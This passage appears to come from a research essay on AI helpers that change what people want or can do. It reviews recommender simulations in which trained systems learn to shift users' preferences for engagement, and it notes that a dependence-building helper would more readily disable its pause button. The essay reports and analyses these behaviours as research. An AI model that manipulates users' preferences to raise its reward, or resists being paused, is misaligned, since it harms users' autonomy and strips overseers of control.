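Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks how much weight people should give to values they don't hold yet. His example, taken from Thomas Nagel, is a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he had to weigh his present and future desires equally, he should avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this is irrational, because it asks the man to give what he considers worthless the same weight as what he considers justified. He argues that when desires rest on values or ideals, people have to give priority to the ones they hold now.

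This is probably the best philosophical support for scoring by initial preferences, but it applies to the young man's own choices. He can't step outside his present values, whereas a helper never held them. Parfit also discusses a sceptic who asks why anyone should assume they are more likely to be right now than later. A change of ideals may be growing wisdom or corruption, and Parfit finds neither assumption better justified in general. A helper watching from outside is in the sceptic's position.

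Derek's story comes from Parfit's own life. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted most to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, although he had never decided that poetry mattered less. Parfit expects most people to find it hard to believe that his old wish still gave him a strong reason to write poems. If they are right, a helper that learned of his ambition when he was 20 and still urged him to write at 40 would not be serving anyone.

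### Consent, endorsement and process

One simple rule is that a helper may change people's preferences only if they agree beforehand. This protects Bob, but it also forbids treating a man addicted to opioids who refuses treatment today and would be grateful for it a year from now. If he asked for treatment last month, while sober, the helper has to choose between that request and today's refusal, which is the same problem as in Alice's case. The rule fits moral education even less well, because a three-year-old can't give informed consent to becoming honest.

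Judging a change by whether the person endorses it afterwards handles the addicted man better. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. Treating the addicted man would pass this test, since he would approve once he recovered. But so would converting Bob, who is delighted afterwards, and so would teaching a child to despise the neighbours, because the change itself produces the approval. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew therefore suggests requiring approval both before and after, and ParetoUD generalizes that condition to long series of actions. It again protects Bob but leaves the addicted man untreated.

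A helper could instead wait for the effect of its influence to wear off before asking for approval. Whether this works depends on how long the effect lasts, which varies between experiments with chatbots. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking a problem through with a language model sharply shifted people's value priorities, although the model didn't name or argue for any values. The shift had receded by the next task, so an hour's wait might have been enough. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgement were still there after 14 days, so even a two-week wait would have been too short.

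A third approach is to judge a change by how it comes about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones. One plausible test is whether people knowingly take part in the change and can slow, stop or reverse it. This test can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's without judging exercise or conspiracy theories, provided that she chose the trainer and can switch it off.

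For the addicted man, the test allows counselling he can walk out of but not a locked ward, even if he would later be glad he was kept there. Defenders of the locked ward can reply that the addiction had already failed the same test, because the drug created the craving without going through his judgement. Medical ethics similarly gives less weight to a refusal that comes from coercion or illness. That seems right for some patients, but it is a dangerous rule for a helper whose score rises when people accept treatment, because the helper can then raise its score by judging them incapable of refusing.

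Moral education is a harder case for this test. Children practise sharing before they can understand the reasons for it, as Aristotle recommended, so a strict version of the test would reject a good upbringing along with indoctrination. Under a looser version, the process passes if it leaves the child able to question it later. This gives better answers, but it places a high value on questioning, which some communities don't share. Leaving the child alone doesn't avoid the problem, since other children and advertisers will then shape its values.

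*Who's in Charge?* (2026) turns the distinction into working rules for judging real conversations with chatbots. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. A change is also acceptable if the user's values shifted because the AI corrected a factual mistake. The requirement that the view feel authentic again relies on the user's endorsement, which Bob could give after his conversion. The rule about facts is more useful because it doesn't depend on what he feels.

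### Limits on influence instead of a single score

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make factual accuracy part of the formal model. They add the person's beliefs to it as a separate variable, and let the helper pursue its best estimate of the person's wellbeing only within five limits. It must not let short-term wants, goals, identity and values conflict too much, and the person must endorse the whole course of events at the end. It must not, on average, increase factual error in the beliefs that shape preferences. When unsure what someone wants, it should favour keeping their options open. The remaining limit caps its influence:

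Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences expected under the helper's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. The first bound limits the speed of change, and the second limits the total change.

Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction, since doing nothing always qualifies. This is a little unfair, because ParetoUD rules out doing nothing whenever there is an improvement that no reachable preferences oppose, as it did with Charlie. But their own limits do better on the two cases that no formula based on ratings alone gets right together. If the conspiracy theories are false, the limit on factual error protects Bob and still lets the trainer nudge Diana. That limit doesn't help when nobody is mistaken about the facts, as with a religious conversion or Derek's poetry, and Kanwal and Tran say it should not apply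 to moral disagreement.

The other limits are easier to satisfy in the wrong way. An addicted man who loves his family is in conflict with himself, and a helper could end the conflict by treating the addiction or by making him stop caring about his family. The second would be beneficiary tampering. Requiring him to endorse the result would not rule this out, because by then he wouldn't mind. The cap on influence might, but only if someone chooses a measure of distance that counts losing his love for his family as a larger change than losing his craving.

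Choosing the baseline also involves much of the moral judgment. Kanwal and Tran sensibly suggest comparing an AI teacher with a human tutor instead of with no teacher, but this means the designer has already decided how much a good tutor should change a pupil. For addiction, they concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate, because leaving the person alone preserves the harm. They do not specify the baseline, the distances or any of the thresholds, and they report no experiments.

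*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge a helper by the whole history of its dealings with people. The proposal measures satisfaction over whole sequences of events, and its requirements can depend on what happened earlier. Such a rule could require Alice's assistant to remind her of her first instruction before it orders the fast food, and to stop soothing her worries in the meantime. The rule would still have to specify what the assistant should do if she hears the reminder and orders anyway.

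## Whether recommender systems change what users want

Bob is fictional, but many people believe that social media converts real users in much the same way. A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone, usually to increase engagement, which companies measure in clicks, likes and viewing time. Such systems are the most cited real case of beneficiary tampering, largely because of an argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a program built to maximize clicks will do more than show people what they already like. It will learn to make them more predictable, because it can then pick items they are more likely to click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the program would push users toward the extremes.

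Russell supports this mainly by reasoning about what the objective rewards rather than by measuring users. The argument describes real platforms only if four claims are true: the objective rewards changing users, training finds a policy that does so, recommenders in actual use change what people want, and the change moves people toward preferences that are easier to predict or satisfy. Each claim needs its own evidence, although people often take evidence for one as evidence for all four. An objective can reward a policy that training never finds, and a recommender can change people without being rewarded for it.

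### Immediate clicks and long-run engagement

As with Bob, whether the objective rewards changing users depends mostly on its time horizon. A system trained on immediate clicks is rewarded only for the response to its current recommendation, while one trained on long-run engagement can earn more reward by showing something nobody clicks on if this makes later recommendations more successful.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates the difference with a simulation. Its recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing right-wing posts gradually makes this user more attached to the left, which raises their chance of clicking on a left-wing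 post to a maximum of 75%.

A system that maximizes immediate clicks shows this user only left-wing posts and gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose ten right-wing posts are enough to reach the limit. A system that begins with those ten gets an average of 1 click from them and 15 from the 20 left-wing posts that follow, or 16 in total. Like the real-time reward that favoured converting Bob, the long-run score counts every click equally, whether it comes before or after the user's preferences change.

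Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, and count it as learnable if the system has a control incentive over the user's interests. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Path-specific objectives, a proposed repair, leave out reward gained by changing users' interests.

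The incentive to change users' preferences exists only if some preferences bring more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect this. A platform may have more content for some preferences than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones. Both reasons are plausible, and either would be enough to create the incentive.

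### What simulated recommenders learn

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. They used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method whose simple version provably converges toward the best policy. With left-wing and right-wing users, the recommender learned to spend about a quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then spent the next quarter mainly showing posts from the opposing side, and the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It did the same with users it had not been trained on. It showed the centrist user centrist posts, because nothing in the simulation could polarize that user.

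Tampering brought little extra reward, however. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy although a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a designer could rule out tampering without losing much reward, at least in this environment.

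In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' preferences are directions on a circle. At each step, a user sees a selection of items and picks one according to the Boltzmann model. Users also shift their preferences toward what they expect to be shown, as in an economic model of how people choose their own tastes. Users with preferences in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers thus built in the incentive Russell described, for a recommender to make users more predictable.

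The researchers trained one recommender on immediate engagement, one on long-run engagement, and one on long-run engagement with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table shows how well the items users picked matched three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
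|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the immediate one, and it moved users' preferences into one small region. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The immediate recommender also moved users toward that region, though less strongly. A short horizon therefore removes the reward for changing users' preferences but may not prevent the change.

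The penalty adds the other two scores to the objective with equal weight, so the system scores well only if its recommendations would also have suited users as they were earlier and as they would have been without its influence. Engagement falls by about 30%, which leaves the penalized recommender below even the immediate one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

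The penalty also requires estimating preferences that nobody can observe. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded histories of simulated users, and it predicted fairly well how preferences would shift under a new recommender. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, the unpenalized long-run system, giving it a combined score of 8.91. The true score was 6.33, which the researchers could calculate only because the users were simulated.

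### When a short horizon is not enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how the incentive to change what users want can return even when a recommender is trained on immediate clicks. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise the score but the program doesn't learn it, and revealed if the program tends to learn it.

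They tested this with a simple game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so cooperation often spread through the population, even though each copy's own training ignored the future. Even without a population, Q-learning with a horizon of one step kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. This happened because a program that was cooperating had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it associated cooperation with high rewards.

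They then simulated a news site. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click on and chooses which article to put at the top. Seeing an article at the top makes that type of visitor more interested in its topic, and visitors who don't care for the top article come back less often. The network can therefore become more accurate by learning to predict clicks better, by changing visitors' interests, or by driving away visitors who are hard to predict. Driving visitors away changes nobody's preferences, but the site's statistics would look much the same.

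Selecting among 20 copies for accuracy every ten steps made the recommenders accurate sooner than training without selection. They also changed visitors' interests more and changed the mix of visitors faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the copies between separate groups of visitors, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

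Something similar could happen at a company that trains its recommenders on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version has the most active users after a two-month trial. Choosing versions this way would reward long-run changes in users, even though the training did not.

All three simulations were designed so that recommendations change users and some of those changes raise the score. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to change users. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training methods can find a tampering policy where one exists, but they don't show that one exists for real people. Real people may react more slowly and less regularly than the simulated users, which would make such a policy harder to learn.

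### Experiments with YouTube-style recommendations

Much of the early evidence about real platforms came from audits, in which researchers record what a platform recommends to automated accounts or volunteers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several audits of YouTube, whose results were mixed. A team that ran 100,000 automated accounts argued that the site steered right-wing users toward extreme content. Another team found that after an account switched to moderate videos, its extremist history soon stopped affecting its recommendations. But audits can't show how recommendations affect viewers' opinions.

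Liu and colleagues therefore built a copy of YouTube and ran four preregistered experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while for the others two did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about their opinions a week before and immediately afterwards.

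The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But nearly all the effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small and came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05.

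These results are informative because the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The videos could also persuade people. In some cases, starting moderates on a liberal rather than a conservative video had an effect two or three times that size. The remaining experiment tested whether opinions are changed by a rabbit hole, in which each video is more extreme than the one before. YouTube's real recommendations did not follow this pattern, so the researchers built such sequences themselves and assigned people to watch them. They again found no substantial effect.

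### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they showed some of these users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

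In a companion experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content there. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Again, their attitudes did not measurably change.

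Experiments on X have found effects. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one without the company's help (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for seven days. A language model identified posts expressing hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into others'.

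Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years' increase in partisan hostility in the United States. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but these feelings had faded by the final survey.

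Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

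| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects of switching on were statistically significant. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching on moved people's opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how hostile they felt toward the other party. Opinions seem to have moved mainly among Republicans and independents.

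Most of these outcomes are political opinions, not preferences about content. The last row is closer to what users want, because following an account is a request to see more from it. That figure comes from only 556 people who let the researchers see whom they followed, but it is consistent with another result. After the algorithm had been on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in people's chronological feeds than it would otherwise have been.

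### What a few weeks can miss

The new follows may also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people come to follow accounts the algorithm promotes and keep following them when it is off. If so, the result of removing the algorithm from people who have used it for years is weak evidence of how it first affected them. This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways that made them react differently. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but these did not include personality.

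Small effects may also accumulate. Suppose a session on YouTube shifts someone's opinion by 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1, far too little for Liu and colleagues to detect. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new session, the total never exceeds 0.002, however long the person keeps watching. If only 1% fades, the total approaches 0.1, more than twice the smallest shift the experiments could reliably detect. We can't tell the two cases apart from the shift after a single session, because they differ only in how fast the effect fades.

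An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves everyone else's feeds unchanged. If ranking by engagement affects what politicians say and what newspapers print, those changes reach the treatment and control groups equally, and comparing the groups won't reveal them. None of this shows that large long-term effects exist. The effects measured on X could fade in a month. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warns against generalizing from Piccardi and colleagues' results, which come from the most heated phase of an election and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

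### Change that nobody optimized for

Even a lasting change in users would not show that a recommender had been optimizing for it. In the YouTube and reranking experiments, the researchers chose what to promote, so any effect shows only that content can influence people. Gauthier and colleagues tested a real algorithm, but its effect on opinions could be a by-product of favouring popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An algorithm that favours popular posts could shift opinions even if the shift did nothing to advance its objective. The preferences of the platform's owner could also affect what the algorithm promotes.

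Ranking by popularity can have such effects without any planning. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model with experiments in which hundreds of people used rankings that responded to their activity. It found that rewarding engagement and personalization amplified extremism and polarization. To have this effect, a ranking only has to count reactions and move the most popular items up, which influences the next round of reactions.

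Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering suggests a better test, although outsiders can't carry it out. A company could train one recommender on immediate clicks and another on long-run engagement, then look for cases where the second gives up clicks now and recovers them later because users' tastes have changed. The policy in their simulation began in this way, with a run of posts that the user was unlikely to click on. The same difficulty arises with chatbots trained on user approval, which may change people's views whether or not training rewarded the change.

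### Whether users become easier to predict

None of the field experiments measured whether people became more predictable, and more predictable people are not necessarily easier to satisfy. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a user who clicks on left-wing posts 40% of the time leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each click, and polarizing that user to 75% reduces this to 0.81 bits. But a user who clicks only 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but useless to a platform that wants clicks, so Russell's claim has to be about predicting which items a person will click on.

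Extreme views might make that easier, but the evidence that hostility increases engagement is weak. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Changing how many hostile posts people saw had no significant effect on how often they liked or reshared posts, or on how long they spent on X. Most of the differences were in the direction Russell would predict, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might detect a small effect.

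Gauthier and colleagues found that people used X more after switching to the algorithmic feed. But the new feed may have suited the preferences they already had rather than changing them. To test this, researchers could later show both groups the same new posts and compare how much they engage and how well a single fixed model predicts their choices.

The claim about the objective is therefore the best supported of the four. If recommendations can move people toward preferences that bring more engagement, an objective that counts long-run engagement will reward doing so. The simulations are good evidence that training can find such policies, but they don't show that it has done so on any real platform. There is moderate evidence that a deployed recommender has changed what some people think and whom they follow. Most of that evidence comes from one experiment on X, and the experiments on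 Facebook and Instagram found no measurable change in attitudes. The claim that recommenders move people toward preferences that are easier to predict or satisfy is still a conjecture.

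## Helpers that maximize success and create dependence

A helper can also change what people are able to do. Researchers can study this more easily than changes in what people want, because they can take the helper away and test people.

The simplest proxy for care is success, where a designer rewards the helper whenever the person gets the result they wanted. The helper can't earn this reward unless the person gets the result, but the reward doesn't depend on how much of the work the person did. If a student ends up with a good essay, a chatbot earns the same reward whether it gave some advice or wrote the essay itself.

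### Success, competence and reliance

Assisted success is how often a person succeeds at a task with the helper available, and competence is how often they would succeed alone. Reliance is how much of the work they leave to the helper. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet for every sum relies on it heavily but can still add without it. A person depends on a helper when they rely on it for something they can't do well alone.

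In Du and colleagues' example of the blocked hallway, the robot could carry the person instead of moving the heavy objects aside. Du and colleagues think either could be appropriate, depending on the context, but they designed their empowerment bonus to favour clearing the path. A reward for success would favour whichever method got the person to the far end more reliably.

After the robot leaves, a person can still use a hallway it cleared, but a person it carried is stuck again on the way back. Clearing the path doesn't make anyone better at moving heavy objects, though, so the next blocked hallway would stop both people. Only teaching would help there, perhaps by showing them how to use a lever. Du and colleagues measured success only with the assistant present, so their results don't show whether it left people more or less able to manage alone.

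### Doing the task or coaching

Suppose a helper can do a task for someone or coach them through it. If it does the task, it succeeds 95% of the time and leaves the person's skill at 30%. If it coaches, the person succeeds 70% of the time and their skill rises to 80%. The last two columns show the average success rate when the helper is absent for some of the tasks.

| | Success with helper | Competence alone | Helper absent 10% of the time | Helper absent 50% of the time |
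|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| Coaching | 70% | 80% | 71% | 75% |

A helper rewarded only for success in its presence will do the task. If it is absent for a share q of the tasks, the averages are

doing: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.30q
coaching: 0.70(1 − q) + 0.80q

Coaching gives the higher average when q, the share of tasks for which the helper is absent, is more than a third. If the tasks people face alone matter k times as much as the others, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2k), which is about 5% at k = 10.

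These figures assume that the helper coaches every time. If ten sessions are enough to teach a lasting skill, the helper can coach for the first ten tasks and do the rest itself. The coaching loses 2.5 successes in total but adds half a success for each later task that the person faces alone, so five such tasks make up for the loss.

The helper can make the person dependent without intending to. Its objective omits the person's competence, so it takes away their chances to practice whenever this raises success, much as the helper in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices whatever its objective omits.

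A designer might instead reward the helper for the difference it makes, calculated as the person's success with the helper minus their competence without it. This objective is worse, because doing the task scores 65 points while coaching scores −10, and the helper can raise its score further by letting the person's skill decline, which would be beneficiary tampering. Comparing success with the person's competence before the helper arrived would remove that incentive, but the helper would still get no credit for skills the person uses after it has gone.

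Rewarding a helper only for building a person's competence causes the opposite failure. The helper might let a traveller miss a flight because working out the timetable is good practice.

### Powers that last only while the helper works

Empowerment can also fail to reveal dependence. Suppose the woman at the junction can't open any of the eight doors, but a helper opens whichever one she names. Each request leads to a different room, so she has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as if she could open the doors herself, because the formula treats the helper as part of her surroundings. If the helper breaks down, she has 0 bits. Effective empowerment has the same problem because it also takes the helper's behaviour as given.

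Heitzig and Potham's proposed measure counts the goals a person can attain and assumes that the helper keeps following its policy. To discourage dependence, they suggest that the helper plan as if it might stop working at any step, with a probability δ greater than 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the helper's discount factor.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step puts about half of the total weight on the time after the failure. In the coaching example, coaching wins once that share exceeds a third, so an assumed failure rate of about 0.5% per step is enough.

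Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the helper account for the possibility that it will become corrupted and try to reduce human power. This gives it a reason to avoid arrangements in which a hostile helper could do great damage. For example, a person who relies on a robot to carry them everywhere would be vulnerable if the robot became hostile.

The paper tests neither adjustment. A helper that greatly overestimates its chance of failing would coach people who would have been better off if it had done the task for them. It could also prepare for failure by installing a second helper, which protects people if the first breaks down but doesn't improve their skills.

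Dependence also makes a helper harder to switch off. As people's skills decline, they lose more power while Heitzig and Potham's helper is paused, and the greater that loss, the more readily the helper disables its pause button.

### Trials that take the helper away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this kind of dependence in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops.

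The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but not the answer. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table gives average grades as percentages of full marks, adjusted for differences between students.

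| Students practised with | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and lowered exam grades by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades and had no measurable effect on exam grades.

GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might simply have misled students. Bastani and colleagues tested this by comparing practice problems it often got wrong with ones it usually got right. Its errors lowered grades on the practice problems but had little detectable effect on the matching exam questions. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch.

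The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. It also fits the coaching example poorly, because GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base even on the practice problems, so a designer who cared only about assisted success would have picked the harmless version. GPT Base probably did worse because GPT-4 often got the mathematics wrong. With a current model that nearly always gets such problems right, handing out answers would probably produce the highest practice grades, and the conflict between success and learning would be sharper.

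Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most with at least seven years of coding experience, to complete two tasks as fast as they could using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster on the tasks.

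The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
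| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups in the first and fourth rows both let the assistant write the code, but the fourth group then asked questions about it. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, the stronger learners stood out because they used AI in this way to build understanding. However, the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned more under any conditions.

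*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when asking was easier, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Again, the result doesn't show whether asking caused the lower scores, because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask.

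Other studies have found gains. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* measured a learning gain of 17% from mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. This doesn't contradict the Turkish trial, because the comparison group there had a textbook and notes. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring can support disadvantaged students' ability to manage their own learning if the AI isn't allowed to give answers. Both results suggest that the design of the help matters a great deal, but rewarding a helper for immediate success doesn't favor designs that teach.

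Outside a trial, it is hard to tell from people's work whether they have learned anything. A programmer who uses AI in place of practice can submit programs as good as those of one who uses it to practise better. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit programmers who practise with AI and exclude those who use it as a substitute for practice.

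A company that logs only assisted work would miss that difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that most large-scale data on AI use has the same problem, because it records how people use skills but not how they acquire them. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the existing trials are too short and narrow to show that it is.

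### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Failing to learn something is different from losing a skill. The most cited evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

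The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were already experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

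A newer trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
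|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Adjusting for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after they lost access to it than before they got it.

The Norwegian result is fairly strong evidence against a large general effect. In the Polish study, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. But the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, which might be mainly what less attentive doctors miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it,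 so they may never have come to rely on it.

Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If unassisted detection falls by 6 points but detection with AI stays 8.1 points above the original unassisted rate, average detection still improves as long as doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. For a hospital that uses AI every day, the loss would matter mainly when the system fails. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American after the first that there was no established remedy for deskilling.

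### Losses that people don't notice

In the Turkish trial, students who practised with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they hadn't. So asking people whether a helper is good for them may not reveal a loss of competence.

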